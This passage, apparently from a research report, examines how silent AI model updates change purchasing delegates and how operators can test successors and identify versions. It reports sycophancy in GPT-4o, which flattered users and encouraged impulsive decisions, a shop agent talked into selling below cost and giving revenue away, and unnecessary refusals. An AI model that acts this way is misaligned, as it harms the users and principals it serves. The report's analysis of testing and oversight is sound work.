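Most of the public evidence comes from companies' accounts of problems with chat and coding products, not delegates that buy things. Researchers have also tested the same model name at different times, and a few experiments have had different models act as buyers and sellers.

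### A model that became too agreeable

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

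OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It seems to have weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt before launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't proactively announce the change.

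A similar change could hurt a buyer who uses a model to negotiate. The seller writes many of the messages the model answers, and a model trained to please whoever is writing might agree to a higher price. This is a guess, because OpenAI's account doesn't cover bargaining.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all meant to change the model's personality and helpfulness. A defender of the first position could reply that one rollback is not many, but the number of rollbacks shows how often a company regretted a change, not how often behavior changed. OpenAI might have been happy with an update that made the model a softer negotiator.

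Automated monitoring has the same limitation. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring tools had detected more content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI had only meant to improve the length of the model's answers. This monitoring is useful, but it wouldn't detect a delegate that pays $2 too much for a sensor.

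### Users who wanted the old model back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and simultaneously removed GPT-4o from its consumer apps (Willison, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). Many users complained. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let Plus subscribers keep using GPT-4o, and it was back by August 13, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day.

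Some of the users who wanted GPT-4o back missed its warmth and also said they needed more time to move their creative work to another model. Style matters less when a delegate is buying sensors for a manufacturer. A seller who has dealt with a friendly delegate for a week might be put off if it became curt after an update, but the manufacturer would probably accept that for a lower price.

The complaints that week had more than one cause. In the statement Willison reproduced, Altman also said that the "autoswitcher", which chooses a model for each request, had broken for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". So some people were complaining about the new model's manner and others about a fault that OpenAI could repair. A user who got a bad answer on August 7 couldn't easily tell which problem had caused it.

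Many replacements attract much less attention. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. The release notes describe several updates that year as improvements in tone or style. GPT-5.3 Instant, released that March, was also meant to reduce the "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats that can interrupt a conversation. OpenAI had said in January that it was working on unnecessary refusals. How readily a model refuses is separate from its style or skill, and updates can also make it refuse more. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes controls for companies that rent models, lists among the possible effects of a silent update new refusals of requests the model used to accept, lower accuracy, and output that other software can no longer read. The change would be easier to notice if it made a purchase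 order unreadable.

### Worse work from the same model

Several of the best-documented declines in quality happened without a new model version. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. Anthropic traced the reports to three bugs in the systems that run the models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and from Sonnet 4 for about eight. A compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

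According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the first Sonnet 4 problem lasted from August 5 to September 4, and detailed reports from users helped to isolate the bugs. Because the bugs were intermittent, a delegate could have written a sensible offer in one message and a poor one in the next. An operator who ran a quick test between the two might have found nothing wrong.

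Something similar happened with Claude Code in spring 2026, but this time the causes were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes.

| Change | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session, which a bug repeated on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
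| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Scores fell 3% on one evaluation |

Users reported problems before Anthropic could confirm them. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its staff didn't initially reproduce the problems in their own use of the product or in evaluations. Anthropic later reversed the first and third changes and fixed the bug in the second.

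The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents, so they could have affected a purchasing delegate. They did not affect customers who sent requests directly to the models, so two delegates using the same version of Opus could have behaved differently depending on whose harness they ran in.

Most users kept the lower reasoning default even though Anthropic explained it in a message inside the product and later made the setting more visible.

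OpenAI made a comparable mistake in ChatGPT. On January 10, 2026, while shortening the thinking time for some settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, it accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too. It restored that setting on February 4. For those 25 days, people who had chosen Extended for more careful answers got less thinking than before.

These problems lasted from a few days to about five weeks. A 30-day sensor mandate could have started and finished during one of the longer ones, and fixing the delegate afterwards would not have recovered the money.

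They also pose a problem for the second position. A key-person clause that names a model snapshot would have let the delegate keep bargaining throughout, because the snapshot never changed. The authorization-continuity rule is broader because its control-state class includes changes to instructions and the harness. But a monitor in the manufacturer's purchasing system couldn't have observed a compiler fault on Anthropic's servers.

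### What complaints and postmortems can establish

Complaints were the first sign of most of these problems, but they are a poor guide to how serious a problem is. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had canceled their subscriptions over Claude Code's performance, and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks." The only measured decline in Anthropic's account is the 3% drop from the instruction to keep answers short. The complaints and the measurement could both be accurate, because the other two changes may have done more damage and an average can hide serious failures on difficult work.

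Session logs are better evidence of changed behavior than users' impressions. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away (InfoQ, 2026). The equivalent in the sensor purchase would be a delegate that makes an offer before comparing quotes. Logs like these can show when behavior changed, but the cause is harder to establish because the users' tasks may have changed too. In this case, the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's explanation, although the company did not confirm every claim in the audit.

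A company's postmortem can identify what caused a change in behavior, because its engineers can examine the code and reverse one change at a time. But the company decides which incidents to investigate and what to publish, and it usually investigates only after somebody notices a problem. Thousands of programmers use the same coding agent and can compare experiences online, whereas a manufacturer making one purchase has little to compare it with. If an update had made delegates slightly worse at negotiating, there might have been no complaints and therefore no postmortem.

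### The same model name, tested twice

Repeating a test can reveal changes that nobody has complained about. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts. They also measured how often a version disagreed with itself when asked the same question again, and reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference between versions is evidence of an update's effect only if it exceeds this ordinary variation.

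More recent studies have examined conduct as well as accuracy. In a 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Naser traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. *A Calibrated Instrument* criticizes this research for not stating how small a change each test could detect. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a finding of no change means the model stayed the same or the test was too crude.

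Two studies from 2026 suggest that fixed snapshots don't always prevent this kind of drift. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as the evaluator in an experiment on agents that adapt themselves. A measure of coupling averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. After checking that the protocol and snapshot name were the same, the study called a silent model update the only plausible explanation. However, a change in the software that serves the model could have had the same effect, and a bug in the experiment's code might also explain the eight exact zeros. This single case is a good reason to repeat tests on a pinned model, but it is little evidence of how often such changes happen.

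*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a more selective change. Between June and August, one measure of bias in a pinned model halved while a related measure stayed exactly the same. An operator who tracked only the second measure would have missed the change. The model's use of extended reasoning also changed, from 59% of repeated trials in June to all of them in the configuration that the researchers later used in its place. After a similar change, a delegate might still obey its price limit but no longer consider whether an offer is too high.

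The largest search for silent changes, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), monitored 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. The researchers sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for shifts larger than the normal fluctuation. They found 37 likely changes at 29 of the services.

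Fireworks had the highest rate, about 2.2 changes a year per service. Chutes, which accounted for 71 of the 189, had about 0.8. If changes were spread evenly over time, a 30-day mandate would have about a one in six chance of including one at Fireworks and one in 16 at Chutes. These rates may not apply to other providers, because the method works only where a provider reveals the probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to models, did so.

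The method can detect a single step of additional training, which might make no noticeable difference to a negotiation, so the 37 changes can't be counted as 37 changes in conduct. They still suggest that published incidents are a small part of the total. The count also leaves out changes that did not affect the monitored probabilities and changes at providers that hide those probabilities.

### What different models buy

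Shopping experiments come closer to the sensor purchase. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store with eight products in two rows of four and asked AI agents to choose a good product for a typical person. When they moved an agent from a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release, each product's share of purchases changed substantially, and the agent's preference shifted from the bottom row to the top.

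This is a controlled example of an ordinary update changing what an agent buys. Neither preference helps the customer, so the change was neither an improvement nor a decline in skill. A seller could gain or lose orders because of the update without changing its product or price. Telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect, so an operator may not be able to fix such a bias by adding an instruction.

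Newer models mostly made fewer mistakes. In one test, a product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 still missed slightly cheaper products about 9% of the time. The newest models in the study made almost no mistakes when told to stay within a budget or buy a certain brand. An update might therefore make the sensor delegate better at obeying the $50 limit but also change its preferred seller for no good reason.

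Models from different companies also chose differently when offered the same fitness watches. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. This is a reason for the sample change plan to require the manufacturer's approval before a switch to another provider's model.

### Bargaining with a stronger or weaker model

In December 2025, Anthropic tested bargaining with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices, and Claude agents then negotiated for them without checking back. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and instructions. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one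 of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 more per item |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 less per item |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is neutral on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.05 against 4.06 |

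The average price was $20.05, so a buyer with Opus saved about 12%. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. If a weaker model overpaid for sensors by 12%, a $46 sensor would cost about $51.50. That is above the manufacturer's $50 limit, so the delegate would either pay $50 or lose the deal. The real difference would probably be smaller, because sensors, unlike used bikes, have list prices.

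Opus and Haiku are also different sizes of model, not successive versions of one, so a normal update is more likely to give the manufacturer a better negotiator than to replace Opus with Haiku. But services do switch to smaller models. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback in ChatGPT for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. An operator that did the same during a busy week could cost the manufacturer money without installing anything new.

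A stronger model gained sellers about as much as it saved buyers. If the seller's delegate gets a better model on day 8, the manufacturer may pay more even though its own delegate hasn't changed, and no rule about the manufacturer's grant can solve that problem. A buyer who compares its results before and after its own update could also mistake the effect of the seller's update for the effect of its own.

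The participants mostly didn't notice the difference between Haiku and Opus. Twenty-eight of them had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. Without knowing which model had produced which results, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, which is consistent with chance. The group was too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. A manufacturer would also have less to compare, because it would see the results of only one run, while the participants saw all four. That weakens the first position's reliance on the right to revoke.

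Stricter instructions may not make up for a weaker model. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. Anthropic acknowledges that this is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected their agents' performance.

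### A shopkeeper through three versions

A longer experiment followed one agent through several model changes. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It started on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius moved to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It became better at finding products, setting prices and completing sales, and loss-making weeks became rare.

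The new models may not account for most of the improvement, because Anthropic also gave Claudius better tools, new instructions and a second AI agent as its manager. Anthropic considers the requirement to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer one of the most effective changes. The experiment therefore shows that a delegate can improve over several updates, but not how much the updates contributed.

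Claudius became more skilled with newer models, but it was still eager to please, and employees could still talk it into bad decisions. Anthropic suspects this eagerness comes from training the models to be helpful. If so, a manufacturer whose delegate gives in too easily can't count on the next version to fix the problem.

The experiment was less informative about escalation, meaning when an agent stops to ask a person. Claudius had no access to a payment system in either phase, so it had to check with a human before buying anything, whichever model was running.

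It also gave money away in different ways. After the AI manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue. An operator that tracked only discounts would have recorded a large improvement. Similarly, an operator that tracked only the sensor delegate's price could miss a change if a new version stayed at $46 but agreed to pay for shipping.

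## Whether tests can show that a successor is fit

A change plan is useful only if the operator can tell, before the switch on day 8, whether the new version is good enough to take over. The sample plan for the sensor delegate tested this with 40 simulated negotiations. That is enough to catch a version that always pays $50, but probably too few to check several of the plan's other requirements.

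### From stored cases to live orders

A *regression test* reruns known cases on a new version to see what has become worse. The operator collects cases such as the manufacturer's 20 trial orders, past mistakes, and a seller who quietly changes the delivery date. It defines a correct result for each case and records the old version's results. Then it freezes the collection so that nobody can drop a case because the new version fails it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a collection after any change to the model version, the prompts or the main documents the system uses, and then accepting the change or rolling it back. The new answers don't have to match the old ones word for word, so "We can offer $46" and "Our price is $46" both pass, but an offer of $64 fails.

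In a *shadow test*, the old version keeps negotiating while the operator also sends each of the seller's messages to the new version and stores its replies without sending them. This can reveal problems in how the new version handles messages that nobody thought to include in the regression test, but the operator has to pay to run both versions.

In a *gradual rollout*, the new version's actions take effect, but at first only for a few customers. An operator with 200 delegates might move 10 of them, picked at random, compare the results for a week, and then move 50 more. The operator could also give the new version only new mandates, so that the old version finishes the negotiations it began. A manufacturer with only one delegate can instead start the new version with a small spending limit.

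### Better on average, worse in some cases

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version handles correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an operator runs both versions on 1,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

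The update fixed 70 failures and broke 40 successes, for a net gain of 30. Of the 70 failures that remain, 40 are new. If the new failures are all clumsy emails, the manufacturer should probably accept the update. If they are all cases where the new version denies having made an offer that is still open, the manufacturer should refuse the update, even though the overall score went up.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, divides the number of negative flips by all cases to get a *negative flip rate*, which is 4% here. Some later work divides by the cases the old version got right, which gives 4.4%.

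*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) credits Bansal and colleagues with pointing out in 2019 that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still damage overall performance and trust. Presumably this is because people had learned where they could rely on the old version. Later research found many negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, even between models that differed only in the random values their training started from. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in language models too, and more of them when the overall gain was small. A minor update may therefore need as much testing as a major one.

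*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in agents. It sorted 500 real software issues into groups of similar issues and compared how many a coding agent resolved before and after each of four changes.

| Change | Resolved before | Resolved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
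| New instructions, mainly on submitting finished work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for the agent's commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes helped overall, but every one made some groups of issues worse. The most harmful was a revision of the instructions, which an operator that tests only model updates would have missed. Some groups probably counted as worse only by chance, because a group could contain as few as five issues and any increase in failures counted. Muse and colleagues built a tool that tries a few issues from each group and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. It found the affected groups sooner than testing in random order did.

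In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two small Meta models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions 10 times to separate real changes from luck. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate overall. It was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in law, economics and psychology but did worse in physics. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were noise.

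Sending risky cases back to the old model to avoid an update's losses had limited success in one study. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six updates of small open models. They looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, of negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right. No sign worked best for every task and update. When they sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model in three cases, only one showed a clear net gain, because the old model also got some answers wrong that the new one would have got right. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which closed commercial models don't provide.

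### How much a clean record proves

The manufacturer will want no failures at all of some kinds, such as denying an open offer. But a clean test record doesn't mean the failure rate is zero.

Suppose the new version fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The operator can then ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, which by convention means less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

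*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. When the number of trials, *n*, is more than about 20, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The sample plan included an open offer in only 10 of its 40 negotiations. A version that denied one open offer in four would have about a 6% chance of passing all 10. The operator would need 300 such cases to bring the bound down to 1%. A single failure in 59 trials raises the bound from 5% to about 8%.

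The same formula applies to the old version. The manufacturer trusted it after 20 good orders, which couldn't rule out a failure rate of almost 14%. Requiring 300 trials without a failure from the successor asks for much more evidence than the manufacturer had on day 1. That may still be reasonable, since simulated trials are cheaper than real orders, but the old version's short record weakens any claim that it had proved itself and the new one has not.

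Treating test runs as independent is a strong assumption. Running one negotiation 300 times reveals a lot about that negotiation but little about others. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds that a provider may reuse a stored answer when it gets the same input twice, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. The provider might also update the model halfway through the test.

### The same version, run twice

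An operator also has to compare averages, such as the price per sensor, and an agent's results vary even when nothing has changed. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) had agents do office work in real business software. One model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs that all started from the same state. Another model scored 0.80 on its first run of an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third.

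Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, testing each setup 10 times on the same 500 issues that Muse and colleagues used. Each setup's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so some of the 5.4-point gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 could be luck. Setting the models to always pick the most likely next token didn't eliminate the variation. In one example, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They went on to look in different places, and only the second fixed the bug.

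The number of runs that each version needs is roughly

*n* = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference the operator wants to detect. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 is there because both versions vary, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a typical σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark and a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the work.

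The sample plan allows the average price to rise by no more than $1 a sensor. Forty negotiations per version are enough to detect a $1 difference if prices have a standard deviation of about $1.60. If the standard deviation is $3, the operator needs 142 per version. With 40, a version that pays $2 more than the old one would still appear to meet the $1 limit about one time in 15. The operator can reduce the variation by having both versions face the same simulated sellers, because a stubborn seller then raises the price for both.

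The number of runs needed to detect a difference also depends on the task. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that detecting a 3.4-point gap between two methods for automatically improving agents takes 5 runs of each on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on a command-line benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting the effect of one model upgrade on one coding task takes about 21 runs of each version. The upgrade also improved results more than twice as much in one harness as in the others, so a provider's published scores can't replace a test in the operator's own harness.

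Bhardwaj estimates that it takes about 100 trials to detect a 10-point drop in one scenario. At $5 to $15 for a complex run on an expensive model, testing 50 scenarios this way would cost $25,000 to $75,000, which could be more than the entire sensor order. Simple runs are far cheaper, and Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227. The operator can reduce the number of trials by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough, which cut the average from 100 to 22 in Bhardwaj's experiments. But the agents in those comparisons passed every time, so the results don't show how well the method catches a version that has become worse.

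Bhardwaj also tested a method for detecting changes in how an agent works, such as how many steps it takes or how much it writes. The method detected differences in 86% of comparisons where pass-or-fail tests detected none. The pass rate was 100% throughout, so these were changes in behavior, not failures. An operator could treat such a change as a reason to read some transcripts.

Small tests often can't show whether a successor is fit, so Bhardwaj adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail. A change plan should specify what happens after an inconclusive result. For the sensor delegate, the safest choice is to keep the old snapshot while the provider still serves it.

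### Why a negotiation is hard to shadow

Negotiations are harder to test than scans partly because a stored negotiation contains no replies to the offers a new version would have made. A shadow test has the same gap, even though it uses live messages. If the old version offers $46 and the seller asks for $48 with delivery in two weeks, the operator doesn't know how the seller would have answered the new version's offer of $43, or what price the new version would have reached.

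The two versions are likely to diverge early. If they would make the same offer 80% of the time, they would match through five rounds in only about a third of negotiations. Even two copies of the old version would diverge. The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared typically did so within the first 1% of their length, though a difference in wording need not lead to a different offer. An operator should therefore also shadow the old version with a second copy of itself, to see how much disagreement is normal.

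The operator can still give the new version the real transcript up to each reply and look only at its next message. This test shows whether the new version would deny the open offer, go over $50 or misread the delivery date. It also matches what happens on day 8, when the new version has to continue a conversation that the old one began. It can't show whether opening at $43 saves money or drives sellers away.

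### Replays, simulated sellers and small orders

A replay takes a past negotiation up to some decision and asks the new version for the next move. Replays take little compute and use the seller's real messages. The operator can compare the results with its records of the old version, so only the new version has to be run. But replays have the same gap as a shadow test, so they work best for duties with a right answer, such as honoring an offer.

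To test the prices a successor negotiates, the operator needs a counterparty that can respond to any offer, usually another AI model playing the seller. The operator can run hundreds of complete negotiations this way, but the results depend on which model plays the seller. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, the stronger model got higher prices as a seller than the weaker one. A successor might pass against one simulated seller and fail against another, so the plan should name several in advance and require a pass against each.

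The operator can also check the simulation by running the old version against it. If real sellers settled at around $46 and simulated ones settle at $42, the simulated sellers concede too much. A match is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the simulation responds realistically to offers the old version never made.

Small live mandates avoid this problem. The new version could buy 20 sensors at a time, with a limit of $1,000 per order, much as the manufacturer tried out the original delegate. However, a seller may bargain differently over 20 sensors than over 1,000, and each offer the new version makes is real. With 10 deals per version and a standard deviation of $3, the operator could reliably detect only a price difference of nearly $4 or more. If each order takes a week of bargaining, the operator also can't fit 20 live orders between an update on day 8 and the end of the mandate on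 day 30 without running several at once. The method suits a standing mandate much better, where the operator can use the first month's orders to check the simulations.

### When the tests look good

OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update before launch. According to OpenAI, its evaluations on stored prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the doubts of some expert testers, and later said that launching the update was "the wrong call".

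Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and were researching related problems, but none of that work had become a launch test. The trial with users had a different weakness, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating used in the update's new training signal. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval. An operator would make a similar mistake by adjusting the delegate's instructions until a simulated seller gave good prices, and then using the same seller for the final test.

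The rollout was also too quick to help, because OpenAI finished it before the problem became clear. Each stage of a gradual rollout has to last long enough for bad results to appear, which can take weeks in purchasing. If a new version accepts a worse warranty in exchange for a lower price, the manufacturer may not find out until a sensor breaks.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems like these even when its user trials look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early. An operator could similarly have a person read 20 transcripts from the new version and let that person stop the switch even if every threshold is met.

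Dividing the tests by type of risk also helps. *Test Before You Deploy* reports a trial in which researchers ran 25 programming prompts three to five times on each of seven Claude models. Login and database code mostly stayed stable, while tasks that required strictly formatted data changed more. One model wrote in the wrong programming language, and another added unrequested material around its output. A single average could have hidden these differences. But the researchers chose the prompts by guessing what might go wrong, and they know of no reliable way to tell whether such a collection covers what matters.

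### What companies do when a model changes

Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working system while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found it took almost no effort. For 55%, the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model.

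These companies were presumably making bigger changes than a routine update, since many will have switched providers. Still, a few weeks is longer than the 14 days' notice Google gave for moving requests from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. A company that needed those few weeks would have to finish its tests after the switch, when it could no longer go back to the old model.

The practices that Marshall describes resemble parts of a change plan. Box, which sells software for managing documents, tests models and harnesses together. Customers of Tetrate, whose software can choose a model for each request, start by using this feature with one team. They make it their default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen. A vice president at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, said that in a coding challenge he would let a small model finish a task that a larger one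 had started, but in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

Fewer companies now seem willing to let tests alone decide. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents allowed automated evaluations to approve some production changes without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey. For a purchasing delegate, though, human review costs little compared with the order, and it is worthwhile as long as the reviewer sees the transcripts as well as the score.

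## Whether anyone can tell which version is acting

A key-person clause that names a snapshot works only if someone can tell when the delegate stops using that snapshot. The same is true of any rule that suspends a grant after an unapproved model change. On day 8 of the sensor purchase, the messages are little help, because the new version writes from the same address, works from the same transcript and may use the same phrases. Asking the delegate which model it runs on is unreliable, because a model can't inspect its own weights and can only repeat what it learned in training or was given in its instructions.

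Software on either side can instead check a *credential*, a digitally signed statement about the delegate. Most proposals for agent credentials are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. None of the proposals below is a finished standard, and they differ on whether a credential should mention the model at all.

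### Credentials that ignore the model

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a *workload*, the usual term for a running piece of software such as a payroll service. Each agent gets one identifier, which stays the same for the life of the workload. It also gets a cryptographic key that proves the identifier belongs to the agent. The language model must never have access to the key, so a hostile seller can't trick the model into revealing it.

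When the harness starts calling a new model on day 8, the identifier stays the same and the credential remains valid, so the delegate looks unchanged to both the manufacturer's purchasing system and the seller.

The drafters had practical reasons for this. According to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June working group meeting, they argued that AI is software and that existing identity standards already do much of what agents need. Authentication, delegation and audit all rely on a stable identifier. If the delegate's identifier changed with every update, the manufacturer would have to piece together one purchase from the records of several apparent buyers. One of the group's chairs said the tricky part would be separating the uses that suit this approach from those that don't.

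Credentials in this design are short-lived, and before renewing one, the issuing system can assess the agent's "posture", which includes its software and configuration. An operator could count the model version as part of the posture and refuse to renew the credential after day 8. But Kasselman and colleagues let each operator choose which signals to assess.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) builds on an earlier draft for platforms that host many agents. Each agent has a permanent identifier that the platform never reassigns, plus properties such as its name, groups and roles. The model isn't among the standard properties, though a platform could add it. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents this draft as exploratory and not as the company's position.

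A credential can also be attached to the task. OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without handing over a password. An authorization server issues the app an access token, and the service that receives the token uses it to decide what the app may do. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that nothing links these tokens to the task the person approved, so a token can keep working after the person has withdrawn approval.

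McGuinness's solution is a record called a Mission. For the sensor purchase, the delegate would submit a structured description of the task, and the server would determine which permissions the task needs. Once someone at the manufacturer approved them, the server would record separate hashes of the task and the permissions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the original. The server would then issue and renew tokens only while the Mission was active.

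On day 8 the Mission is still active, so the new version gets the next token as usual. This implements the first position in software, and the authority ends when the manufacturer revokes the Mission or the Mission expires. Revocation stops new tokens, but a seller's system that doesn't check back with the server may accept an old token until it expires. The basic design also has no "completed" state. If the delegate buys all 1,000 sensors on day 12, the Mission stays active until day 30 unless someone revokes it, so the manufacturer still needs a separate limit on the total.

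### Credentials that name the model

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) argues that any change to an agent's model or tools should void its credential until a person or organization authorizes it again. The proposed certificate extends the format websites use to prove their identity. One field records the provider, model and version. Another contains a hash of the full list of tools, including each tool's version, code and permissions.

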